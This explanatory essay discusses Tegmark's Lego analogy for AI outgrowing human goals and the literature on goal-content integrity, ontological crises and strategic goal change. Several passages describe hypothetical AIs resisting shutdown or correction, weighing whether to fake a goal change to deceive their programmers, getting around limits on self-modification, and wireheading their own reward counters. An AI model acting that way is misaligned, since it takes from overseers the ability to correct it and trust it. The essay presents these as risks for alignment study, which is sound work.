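# Tegmark's Lego analogy for AI outgrowing the goals people give it

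## What did Tegmark say about children, Lego and the goals of AI?

Max Tegmark is a physicist and machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) is a popular account of what could happen if machines outdo people at every mental task. He warns there that an AI might adopt human goals, serve them for a while, and then drop them as it grows smarter. In interviews about the book, he has compared this to children losing interest in their Lego.

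The worry is part of what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI's goals to agree with human ones. A machine can have goals in this sense without having feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning in that it picks moves that lead to a win, and Tegmark's argument requires only this kind of goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with a final goal. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from the book, calls these "ultimate goals" and "subgoals", and illustrates them with a robot in a computer game whose only final goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot can't save any more sheep if it runs into a bomb, so it develops the instrumental goal of staying intact, though nobody programmed that in.

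Much of the argument relies on two more terms. A world model is an agent's internal picture of how the world works, including the agent itself. Tegmark's example is a tennis player who learns to predict what her opponents will do. A better world model helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI has a reason to keep improving its own. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or builds its successor, and each version is better at making the next. Tegmark takes the idea from the mathematician Irving J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that this could happen quickly and leave human intelligence far behind.

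### Learn, adopt, retain

Tegmark worries about advanced AI's competence and considers malice a distraction. Anyone who plays a modern chess engine experiences a machine's goal winning out over their own. A superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than people at reaching its goals, would win out in the same way over everything else people care about. He divides the work of preventing this into three tasks: making the AI learn our goals, adopt them, and retain them.

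It is hard for an AI to learn people's goals because people leave most of what they want unsaid. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible may arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit", even though the car did exactly what the passenger asked. One remedy, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to have machines infer goals from behaviour, but behaviour can be ambiguous too. An AI that watches a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby might conclude that she values the child's life, or that she went in to get warm. One observation isn't enough to tell which is right, and the hope is that a great many would be.

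An AI can learn what people want without adopting their goals, just as people can know what a politician they dislike wants without wanting it themselves. Timing is also a problem. While an AI is weak, its makers can rewrite its goals, but it cannot understand the goals they want to give it. Once it is smart enough to understand them, it may also be powerful enough to refuse them. Children spend years able to understand goals but not yet powerful enough to refuse them, while Tegmark thinks a self-improving AI might pass through this stage in days or hours. Some researchers hope to get around this with corrigibility, which means building an AI that does not care if people occasionally switch it off and change its goals.

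The third problem is goal retention, Tegmark's name for an AI keeping the goals people gave it while its abilities grow. He calls it the thorniest of the three. With his remarks about childhood, he is replying to a well-known argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an agent with a goal has a reason to make sure it keeps that goal. The argument might make goal retention look like the easiest of the three problems, because if it always holds, an AI that has adopted human goals will try to stay friendly permanently.

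### From childhood goals to Lego

Tegmark gave an earlier version of this reply in a short paper of September 2014, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014), where he observed that people gain a great deal of intelligence as they grow up and "do not always retain their childhood goals". The paper mentions no toy or television programme, but it contains most of the later argument, some of it in sentences he reused. When he reworked the passage for chapter 7 of *Life 3.0*, which deals with goals, he added a question about *Teletubbies*, the television series for toddlers, and a thought experiment about a robot built by ants.

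Tegmark made the Lego comparison in an interview about the book, not in that passage. Davey (2017), in *Transcript*, published the interview, which Tegmark gave to Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute. It went online on 29 August 2017, the same day as the institute's excerpt from the book, which appeared on a separate page and mentions the Teletubbies. Tegmark told Conn that children's goals change a lot as they get older, and that nobody should want machines that start out keen to help and later "get as bored with us as our kids get with their Legos".

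Tegmark did not always use the Lego example. In a radio interview that PRI (2017) wrote up that September, he remarked that anyone with children knows that understanding a goal is not enough to make someone adopt it. He then asked, without mentioning children, how to make sure that computers keep our goals "going forward".

The fullest version of the comparison is in a video for Big Think, a publisher of short talks and interviews. Big Think gives no date for the video but describes *Life 3.0* as Tegmark's latest book, so it dates from August 2017 or later. Tegmark uses a family to illustrate the three steps of understanding, adopting and keeping goals. Parents learn that understanding a goal is very different from adopting it, and even children who adopt their parents' goals may not keep them for life. "My kids are a lot less excited about Lego now", he says, and he does not want machines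 to come to see looking after humanity as a similar "little childhood thing". The AI is in the child's position here, but a minute or so earlier he had put it in the parents' position, saying that babies live among people far smarter than they are and that this works out because the parents' goals fit the child's.

The Lego remark in the video gives boredom as the only reason for outgrowing a goal, so someone who knows only the video could easily think Tegmark is predicting that machines will get bored. The book says much more about the causes, and most of it concerns what a smarter agent might find out.

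### The argument in *Life 3.0*

The analogy begins with growing up. People become much more intelligent between infancy and adulthood, and they stop wanting many of the things they used to want. "How many adults do you know who are motivated by watching Teletubbies?" Tegmark asks. He then says there is no evidence that goals stop changing once intelligence passes some threshold. He adds, more boldly, that there "may even be hints" that the tendency to change goals in response to new insight increases with intelligence, but he cites nothing for these hints, either here or in the 2014 paper. The first claim is safe enough, but we would expect to lack evidence about minds far above the human level, since nobody has yet had such minds to study over a lifetime.

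Tegmark proposes a mechanism but gives no data. He sees a tension between improving a world model and retaining a goal, because every goal depends on a picture of the world that may be wrong. Suppose programmers tell a friendly AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of human beings and consciousness, and discovers that there is no such thing as a soul. "Now what?" Tegmark writes, and he does not answer. The AI's goal now refers to something it has learned does not exist, even though it has neither tired of the goal nor rebelled against it. AI theorists call this situation an ontological crisis.

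Tegmark thinks that any goal resting on our present understanding, not just a theological one, could fail in the same way, and he gives "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" as a possible example. In the 2014 paper, he argues as a physicist that the universe is an arrangement of particles, so a well-defined goal for its whole future would have to specify how all the particles should be arranged at the end of time. Under the laws of physics, there may not even be a well-defined end of time. Words such as "good" and "meaningful" came out of human evolution, and there is no guarantee that a superintelligence could define them rigorously. He expects only goals about physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, to stay well defined however intelligent the AI becomes, and he sees no reason to think that pursuing any of those would keep humanity alive. This standard is so strict that people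 have pursued hardly any goals that would meet it, but they have still been able to pursue goals without meeting it.

Tegmark next argues that as an AI models the world, it may also come to understand how it works itself, and it will then see its goal as something its programmers installed. He compares this with what people have done since Darwin. He says our genes optimised us only to pass them on, and that we worked this out, found the goal rather banal, and now use birth control.

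The 2014 paper explains how such a gap can arise. An optimiser with limited resources often cannot build in a perfect procedure for reaching its goal, so it uses rules of thumb that work in the conditions it expects. Evolution gave people a desire for sex rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible, which would have made men eager to donate sperm. Contraceptives satisfy that desire without producing children. Evolution also gave people a taste for sweet food to keep them from starving, and they now satisfy it with diet soda, which has almost no calories. People are loyal to this "hodge-podge of emotional preferences", as Tegmark puts it, and not to the genetic goal behind it. In this comparison, the goal of protecting human values that programmers put into a friendly AI corresponds to the genetic goal. The AI might come to find it banal and look for loopholes in its programming.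 The Lego analogy differs in that the child once loved the Lego, whereas people never cared about the spread of their genes as such.

The last part of the analogy, about ants, appears only in the book's version. Tegmark asks the reader to imagine being a robot built by a colony of ants. The robot improves itself recursively, is much smarter than its makers, shares their goals, and helps them build bigger and better anthills. Eventually it reaches the reader's current level of intelligence and understanding. Tegmark asks whether it would then spend the rest of its days optimising anthills, or develop a taste for questions the ants cannot grasp and find a way to override the urge to protect ants that they built into it. In the same way, a superintelligence might find human goals as vapid as the reader finds those of the ants, and evolve new ones. Tegmark also uses ants in a better-known example,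 found in the Big Think video and elsewhere in the excerpt, in which people building a hydroelectric dam flood an anthill that is in the way. That example is about an AI that never shared our goals, whereas the robot shares its makers' goals at first and outgrows them.

Tegmark's conclusion is cautious. He writes that there may be a way to design a self-improving AI that is sure to keep human-friendly goals forever, but "we don't yet know how to build one — or even whether it's possible". He never says that an AI will lose its goals, only that it "may" find its goal banal and that it is "not obvious" that it will fail to find a way around it. He is arguing against the friendly AI vision, which he associates with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and which rests on a guarantee that an AI that has adopted our goals will try to keep them. A credible story in which it doesn't is enough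 to put that guarantee in doubt. The story is very little help in judging how likely that outcome is, and Tegmark gives no probability. He recommends starting work on all three problems long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### What he has said since

Five years later, Wiblin and Harris (2022) published a long interview with Tegmark, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution...*, for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In it Tegmark again discussed the difficulty of getting an AI to understand, adopt and retain human goals. He said that an AI with the goal of creating a paradise for humans might eventually find this as boring as his kids now found their Legos, which were gathering dust in the basement. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, added that this would hold at least if the machine had been given a tendency towards wanting novelty, creativity or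 stimulation. Tegmark said "Yeah" and moved on. Wiblin's condition addresses the weakness of the analogy, which assumes that a machine can get bored.

By 2022 Tegmark had come to regard giving a machine one perfectly defined goal and letting it run as "very wrong-headed". He preferred an approach championed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the machine does not know at first what people want and has to learn it gradually. Such a machine has an incentive to keep asking questions, since it might otherwise do something its users would hate. Wiblin and Harris also report that he called this an open problem. A machine of Russell's kind has no finished list of human goals to outgrow, but it would still have to keep caring what people want as it became smarter than they are, and Tegmark did not say what would ensure that.

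In 2026 Tegmark put more emphasis on outside control of AI companies and their products. At an MIT symposium recorded by the podcast Pioneers of AI, he argued that companies should have to pass independent tests before releasing a system that could do great harm, just as a sandwich shop has to pass a health inspection before it sells sandwiches. In October he told the physicist Brian Keating that superintelligent AI would amount to a new species, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026). He complained that people who assume humans will stay in charge never explain how they would control billions of machines that are smarter and faster than they are.

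## Why might an AI protect its goals as it grows smarter?

The argument that Tegmark was answering depends on how an agent would judge a proposed change to its own goals. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and is considering whether to want thumbtacks instead. It can only judge the two goals by the one it has now, so it compares how many paperclips each would lead to. Wanting paperclips will almost certainly lead to more. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, use this case to explain why an AI would normally leave its final goal alone. The AI may know that it would be satisfied with thumbtacks after the switch, but that satisfaction produces no paperclips, so it gives the AI no reason to switch.

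Tegmark's own example in the 2014 paper is a brain implant that would raise your IQ but also make you want to kill your loved ones. You might not regret it afterward, but you would still turn it down, because you have to decide while you still love them.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals. He described those goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he gave the example of a book-loving agent that picks up the goal of burning books from a malicious arsonist. This is worse than losing the old goal, since the agent now uses all its abilities against that goal. Omohundro expected AIs to study themselves closely before changing anything, because even a subtle mistake about goals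 could misdirect everything they did from then on.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this tendency goal-content integrity. He argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, because it will then still be working on them. It therefore has a reason now to prevent anything from altering them. The argument doesn't require the agent to be stubborn or fond of its goals. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and he pointed out that people file their tax returns without having any drive to do so.

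The argument applies only to final goals. An intelligent agent will keep changing its instrumental goals as it learns, so an AI that drops one plan for a better one has not lost its goal in the sense that worries Tegmark. Bostrom also thought that goal-content integrity, meaning keeping its final goals unchanged, might matter more to a software agent than survival. Software can copy itself, so deleting a paperclip maximiser does not set back its goal if a copy with the same goal carries on.

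Bostrom and Tegmark disagree most clearly about how intelligence affects an AI's ability to keep its goals. Bostrom expected a more intelligent agent to be better at recognising what would help it reach its goals, including keeping them. On this view, AIs should get better at keeping their goals as they grow smarter. Tegmark suspected that they would get worse at it.

### How much is a goal worth protecting?

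An AI that has reason to protect its goal may still risk losing it if the expected gain is large enough. For example, a hypothetical paperclip-making AI might have to choose between two upgrades. The safe one is certain to preserve its goal and will let it make 200 paperclips. The risky one will let it make 400 if its goal survives and none if it doesn't. If the risk of losing the goal is 40%, the AI can expect 240 paperclips from the risky upgrade (60% of 400), so it accepts the risk. If the risk is 60%, it can expect only 160, so it refuses.

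The AI breaks even at a 50% risk of losing its goal. In general, it should take the risky upgrade whenever that risk is below $1 - S/R$, where $S$ is what the safe upgrade would produce and $R$ is what the risky one would produce with the goal intact. A rational agent will therefore accept more risk for a larger improvement. If the risky upgrade would produce 2,000 paperclips with the goal intact, the AI should accept any risk below 90%.

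Small risks also add up for an AI that improves itself recursively. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each upgrade doubles its output and has a 5% chance of destroying its goal. Each upgrade is well worth taking by the AI's own standard, but after fourteen of them the original goal is more likely than not to have been destroyed. A careful AI would look for safer upgrades or test them on a copy of itself first, but a safe enough upgrade may not exist. The friendly AI vision depends on the goal lasting, and goal-content integrity only gives the AI a motive to preserve it.

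In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but few try to become one because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail.

Bostrom lists things that almost any agent would pursue, including survival, gathering resources and keeping its own desires. Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on the list. In Gallow's model, a superintelligence starts with randomly chosen desires. If it keeps them, it can later pick whichever of two outcomes it prefers. If it changes them, its new desires will determine which one it picks. It may also care about the change itself, so the same outcome counts as a different result if its desires have changed. Keeping its desires therefore gives it the better of two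 results, while changing them gives it only one. If chance sets the value of all three results independently and in the same way, keeping its desires leads to the best one two-thirds of the time.

That is a real bias, but far from certainty. Gallow also models particular decisions without estimating how often a superintelligence would face such decisions.

### What the argument assumes

Without a settled final goal, the agent has no fixed standard for judging a change. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. Omohundro expected an AI to deal with this problem early. Even if its programmers had buried its goals in a complicated algorithm, it would realise that its future versions will also modify themselves and can serve its present goals only if it makes those goals clear.

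Omohundro also gave an economic reason to expect consistent goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and a trader could take their money at each stop. An AI examining itself would want to remove such weaknesses, and once it had removed all of them it would behave as if it had a single utility function. But this pressure may be weaker than it sounds. Bostrom argues that an agent with somewhat inconsistent beliefs has little to lose if it never meets anyone able to exploit them, or if it refuses to bet. The same seems true of inconsistent preferences, so an agent could keep many of them if removing them took more resources than it saved.

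An agent must also foresee a change to its goals in order to refuse it. The brain implant is an easy case because you know in advance what it will do. An AI rewriting a large part of itself may not know how the rewrite will affect its goals. Most of Tegmark's examples of goals that fail through growth or discovery involve changes the agent does not see coming.

The agent also needs some control over changes to its goals, since wanting to keep a goal won't help if someone else can rewrite it. Omohundro thought very capable systems would gain this control whether or not people offered it. If changing its own code would serve its goals, an AI would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. An AI made averse to editing itself might build another program to make the changes for it.

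None of these assumptions requires the goal to be good. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers, since that would leave less time for chess. If programmers give an AI the wrong goal by mistake, it has as much reason to stop them from correcting the mistake as a friendly AI has to stay friendly. So the argument often appears in warnings about AI as well as in hopes for it.

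### When an agent would change its own goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions to goal preservation. One can arise when a goal refers to itself. In Omohundro's deliberately odd example, an agent wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible, so its best option is to rewrite that function. In a similar case from Gallow, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button reverses the change. The agent should still press the left button, even though it will lose its goal by doing so.

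Other exceptions are less contrived. Storing a complicated goal takes up memory, so an agent might delete a part it never expects to use. An agent might also have a final goal about what sort of agent to be, such as Bostrom's example of wanting to be motivated by compassion. He also mentions people who decide to have a child knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not much like children when they decide.

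The exceptions that apply most widely involve other agents. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and let others see it to deter attacks. Bostrom adds that an agent might make itself value keeping its word so that others will do business with it.

Miller and colleagues develop this into a theory of strategic goal change. Their rule is that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to better serve its current one. Changing goals can help because other agents may respond to what the AI wants as well as to what it does. If they responded only to its behaviour, an AI that wants paperclips could apparently just behave in whatever way produced the most paperclips and keep its goal. But if a villain can scan the AI's goals and threatens to destroy everything it values unless it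 changes them, acting as if it had changed won't help.

One paper opens with a short story in which programmers become afraid of their paperclip maximiser and consider switching it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but it works out that it would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared them, and that they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way, since it would make none if switched off. It would prefer to fake the change, but judges that the programmers are too likely to catch it.

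The same reasoning applies to bargaining and blackmail. If two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars or get nothing, one that visibly hates receiving less than 80 will probably get 80. But two such agents would both get nothing. Blackmailers may leave an AI alone if it visibly hates giving in to blackmail.

A series of changes like these can destroy a goal even if the agent approves each one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by changing their goals so that each values both products equally. They then meet an AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented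 this by making the first change on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original goal, though its allies might then have trusted it less.

How often an AI would change its goals for strategic reasons depends on how much it needs other agents. Miller and colleagues think an AI far more powerful than anything around it would probably keep its utility function, whereas fierce competition between equals might push them all towards nearly the same one. Such a change is therefore least likely in the case that most worries Tegmark, where a single superintelligence no longer has to please anyone.

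An AI can appear to change its goal when it hasn't. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal counter for the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and raise the number directly, which would look from the outside like losing interest in chess. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and ignored food. Miller and colleagues argue that such a machine has kept its goal, and that its designers were wrong about what the goal was.

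### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to the argument even in the ordinary cases. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to whatever ends you have, from ends-rationality, choosing your ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality, since they want their conclusion to hold for an agent with almost any goal. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality.

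Suppose a painter wants a wall to be blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button today. She doesn't press it. She paints today, while she still has the goal, and leaves the wall half finished tomorrow, when she no longer wants it blue. The objection is that she never has a goal and fails to take the means it requires.

The natural reply is that there is such a moment, when she decides not to press the button. She wants a blue wall then, and she knows there won't be one unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues answer that the goal itself is a special kind of means, because an agent that abandons a goal fails at it only after the goal is no longer its own.

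It is easier to see what is at stake with two formulas. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ the values an agent has today, and $V_t$ the values it will have at time $t$. One kind of agent chooses the actions with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t).$$

In words, it predicts how the world will go, scores every future state by what it cares about today, and adds up the scores. This agent protects its values, because future states will tend to score badly by today's values if it stops working for them. Another kind of agent maximises the expected value of

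$$\sum_t V_t(s_t),$$

which scores each state by the values it will have when that state arrives. It has no general reason to protect today's values and may be eager to replace them. If it could make itself value grains of sand, it would get an enormous score every day without lifting a finger. A third kind of agent looks only at the next state. If two actions would make the same number of paperclips in that state and one of them also changes its goal, it has no reason to prefer either.

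The painter who leaves the button alone is not an agent of the first kind, and most of what people mean by having a goal seems to involve being one. Someone who says they want a blue wall, but doesn't mind whether they will still be painting it tomorrow, hardly wants a blue wall. So the reply looks right for agents whose goals concern the future. Southan and colleagues are still right that "take suitable means to your ends" does not by itself determine which formula an agent should use. And because their thesis is about what rationality requires, they could accept that many AIs will in fact protect their goals. One practical reason to expect this is that an AI that could satisfy itself by lowering its standards would be of little use for a project lasting months.

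### Would a trained AI have a fixed goal?

The formulas describe an agent that already has definite values, but developers do not write a utility function into a neural network. They train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, and any goals it has result from that training. Omohundro thought this made no difference, because neural networks would face the same pressures as any other design. Gallow raises a more basic doubt about whether a smart machine needs desires at all, but sets it aside for the sake of argument.

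Some alignment researchers think that training is more likely to produce a loose collection of values that apply in different situations and shift as the system meets new situations. Such a system might sometimes willingly adopt a new value. For example, a person raised on rules like "don't steal" and "be kind" may take up a moral theory because those rules don't help them choose between charities. The older values would still limit how far the new one could spread, which partly protects them but lets the whole collection change over time.

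Others reply that such a system's goals would tend to become more stable as it became more capable. An AI that keeps switching between two goals is like two agents taking turns with one body, each undoing the other's work. Whichever is in control has a reason to lock the other out, or they might agree on a compromise. Both would benefit from stability, though they would disagree about which goal to make permanent. If this is right, goal-content integrity may develop only after a period in which the AI's goals could still change, and the goal it ends up protecting could be quite different from the one its developers intended.

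### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, has used the same reasoning in a proposal for keeping superintelligent AI safe. Fortune reported in August 2025 that he wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expected that most superintelligent AIs with this instinct would not want to get rid of it "because they don't want us to die".

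The AI here is like the person who turns down the brain implant. A mother considering an operation to remove her love for her child would judge it by the love she has now, and would see that the child might suffer. Hinton has kept returning to the idea. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reported that he told a conference in Toronto that AIs must care more about us than about themselves, and TechCentral.ie (2026) noted that he was still making the case on Canadian radio that February.

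His word "most" allows for exceptions, and the reasoning assumes an AI that already cares about people. It explains why such an AI would have a motive to keep caring, but not how to make an AI care about people.

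## Is a self-improving AI like a child who loses interest in toys?

A child who gives up Lego may still have the same final goals. Perhaps she built spaceships because it was fun, or because she liked getting better at something difficult, and at fourteen she gets the same things from playing the guitar. In that case, building with Lego was only an instrumental goal, which any sensible agent drops when it finds a better way to achieve its final goals.

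People who expect AIs to protect their goals have a general reply to examples of humans changing theirs. The philosopher Totschnig sets it out in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) before criticising their view. Someone who gives years to a political cause and then leaves it for her family seems to have changed her final goal. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, she probably never had one, because evolution and society left her with a jumble of motives, and different motives guide her at different times. They think a properly programmed machine would have one well-defined goal. Totschnig accepts that their account of humans is probably true of some people some of the time. The reply is less convincing for machines that developers train rather than program, since training may also produce a jumble of motives.

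The reply is also too easy to make. If the child gave up Lego to have more fun, and later gives up the guitar for the same reason, it is hard to see what would count as losing a final goal. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out in *AI prediction case study 5* that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function is allowed to be obscure enough. To show that the child kept her goal, we would need independent evidence of what it was, such as her going back to Lego when someone gives her a hard enough set.

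Even if the child kept her underlying goal, she still stopped playing with the Lego. Tegmark's worry in the interviews is that machines will get bored with *us*, which puts people in the place of the toy. An AI might look after people only because doing so gives it something else it wants. If it then found a better source, it could stop protecting them without any change in its final goal. The failure would be in getting the AI to adopt human goals, not in getting it to retain them. This matters in practice because developers might in principle discover before release that an AI never cared about people for their own sake, whereas an AI whose goal really changes later could pass every earlier test.

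Another weakness of the Lego example is that the child never chooses to lose interest. Goal-content integrity is about changes that an agent foresees and can prevent, but a child's interest fades over months whether or not she wants it to. A six-year-old who is told that she will one day find Lego dull may well be indignant, which is how an agent that wants to keep its goal ought to react. So the example doesn't refute Omohundro and Bostrom, though it does resemble what could happen to an AI whose goals shift during training, when nobody asks whether it accepts the change. For such a system, a growing child may be a better model than an adult deciding whether to have a brain implant.

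Armstrong and colleagues give another reason to take human examples seriously. If an AI could have any motivation a human can have, then people should show the tendencies Omohundro predicts for AIs, and many of them don't. Few people work at becoming more rational, and some avoid it. Armstrong and colleagues cite the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit make people fitter to act for Satan. Omohundro must therefore assume either that superintelligent AIs would have different motives from much of humanity, or that people would develop these tendencies if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find that plausible but say his paper gives no real evidence for it.

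Cotton is an awkward example for them, though, because someone who turns down learning to protect his faith is showing goal-content integrity. Cotton seems to have noticed the tension Tegmark describes between understanding the world and keeping a goal, and he chose to keep his goal.

### Do people change their goals because they become more intelligent?

Tegmark hints that more intelligent minds change their goals more, but children get older and learn more at the same time as they get better at reasoning. Puberty can change what teenagers want without teaching them anything, and so can moving to a school where nobody plays with Lego. Tegmark mixes two causes when he speaks of goals changing "in response to new experiences and insights", since experience can change the goals of someone who is no smarter than before. An AI that merely runs faster might become more capable without learning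 anything that casts doubt on its goal.

A proper test would compare people of the same age. Researchers would measure their intelligence and values early in life, follow them for decades, and see whether the values of the more intelligent ones changed more. They would also have to allow for education, because children with high scores tend to stay at school longer and meet more new ideas there. Totschnig quotes Tegmark's hint to support his own view that reconsidering one's goals is a hallmark of intelligence, but he adds no data.

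Psychologists have generally found that people's interests and personalities tend to become more settled between childhood and middle age, even though people keep learning throughout. This gives little support to the analogy's hint that an AI would outgrow its goals as it learns. But it is weak evidence about AI, because adults also settle into jobs, families and habits that make change difficult.

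Psychologists usually measure stability by the correlation between people's scores at two ages, but this can also mislead here because it only shows whether people keep their places relative to one another. If every child in a class rated Lego exactly five points lower at sixteen than at six, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the whole class had lost interest. A high correlation is therefore compatible with the kind of change that worries Tegmark.

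### Birth control and the goal of the genes

Tegmark's comparison with birth control has a different problem. By his own account, people never had the goal of spreading their genes, so they can't have abandoned it.

Wireheading is a better model. Miller and colleagues attribute it to designers being wrong about the machine's goal. They don't discuss birth control, but their explanation fits it well too. An observer of early humans might have concluded that they wanted as many descendants as possible. People's later use of contraceptives showed that they had cared about other things, which used to lead to descendants.

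On this reading, birth control is better evidence that an optimiser can produce an agent with the wrong goal than that goals fade with intelligence. Such a mistake can stay hidden until conditions change, which should worry developers at least as much as fading goals, since they also select for behaviour and cannot be sure which desire produced it. Tegmark could fairly say that developers would be no better off for knowing that their AI had never shared their goal.

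The economist Robin Hanson objects to the comparison on other grounds in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review of *Life 3.0*. He points out that humans are still evolving, and that over a longer period evolution can select against people who rebel against their genes' priorities. If a desire for large families is partly heritable, for instance, birth control gives that desire an advantage it didn't have before. Developers can likewise retrain an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals. But evolution can correct the rebellion only because the rebels leave the gene pool intact, and developers might not be able to retrain an AI powerful enough to refuse.

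The objection about genes doesn't apply to the robot built by ants, because Tegmark stipulates that it shares its makers' goals. He then asks readers what they would do in its place, and they naturally answer from their own curiosity and indifference to anthills, which the ants had no reason to build into the robot. A robot that cared only about anthills would take up sophisticated questions when the answers helped it build anthills. Bostrom warns more generally, in a passage Totschnig quotes, that we can't assume a superintelligence will share values we associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity or a taste for refined culture. Tegmark's case is stronger if the robot's wish to protect ants is one urge among several, as his phrase "ant-protection urge" suggests. Greater understanding might then strengthen a rival urge, but the robot would need to have had that urge, or some disposition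 to develop it, from the start.

### When a goal refers to something that does not exist

Learning creates a problem for the AI that wants to send souls to heaven. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, analyses the same kind of problem in a less dramatic case. An agent taught classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. It then replaces its world model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Before it can plan, it has to work out what its old goal means in the new model.

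De Blanc's proposal is to translate the new model back into the old one. Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The utility function $U$ gives scores only to states of $O_0$. A translation $\phi$ takes each state $s$ of $O_1$ and gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state $r$. The agent can then score the new state by averaging the old scores:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_r \phi(r\mid s)\,U(r).$$

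With a good translation, either model can be used to make the other's predictions. The agent can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. De Blanc's program started with random translations and repeatedly made small changes that brought the models' predictions closer together.

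He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as common sense suggests.

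The answer is less comfortable if we change the goal in de Blanc's example. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four squares. When the corridor grows to five squares, de Blanc's figures give the fourth square a score of 1 and the middle one only about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is right if the programmer meant "one step from the right-hand end", but wrong if the programmer meant "third from the left". Both descriptions fit the same square until the corridor grew, so the programmer had no reason to notice the ambiguity.

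De Blanc doesn't discuss souls, but the difficulty would be worse with them, because his method looks for the best match available even where no match is good. The AI might end up maximising whatever in its new model behaves most like saving souls did in the old one, perhaps church attendance. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests studying how people cope with ontological crises of their own. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences around a new view of the world. Many former believers still value kindness, which suggests that people can lose their stated reason for a goal and keep much of the goal.

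An agent could avoid these crises if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal. The signal stays well defined whatever the agent learns about atoms or souls. De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent with such a goal may also try to manipulate the signal.

### Could programmers plan for the discovery?

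An AI can keep its goal after a discovery if the goal already covers what the AI might find. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI whose utility function favors one outcome if a conjecture about prime numbers is false and another if it is true. When the AI settles the conjecture, its behavior changes, but its utility function doesn't need to. The programmers in Tegmark's example could similarly have told their AI to get souls into heaven if souls exist and to reduce suffering if they don't.

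If the AI gives probability $p$ to souls existing, and an action $a$ would save $S(a)$ souls if they do, then the action's expected value under the original goal is $p\,S(a)$. For any $p$ above zero, the best action is the one that would save the most souls. An AI that is 99.9% sure there are no souls would therefore still try to get people to go to church, because it has no other goal and all its actions are worth zero if souls don't exist. Tegmark's "Now what?" arises only for an AI that becomes completely certain there are no souls, which a careful reasoner might never do. Such a reasoner would keep pursuing the goal even with almost no evidence left that souls exist, and people might find that as bad as the AI losing the goal.

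Under the conditional goal, the value is

$$p\,S(a)+(1-p)\,W(a),$$

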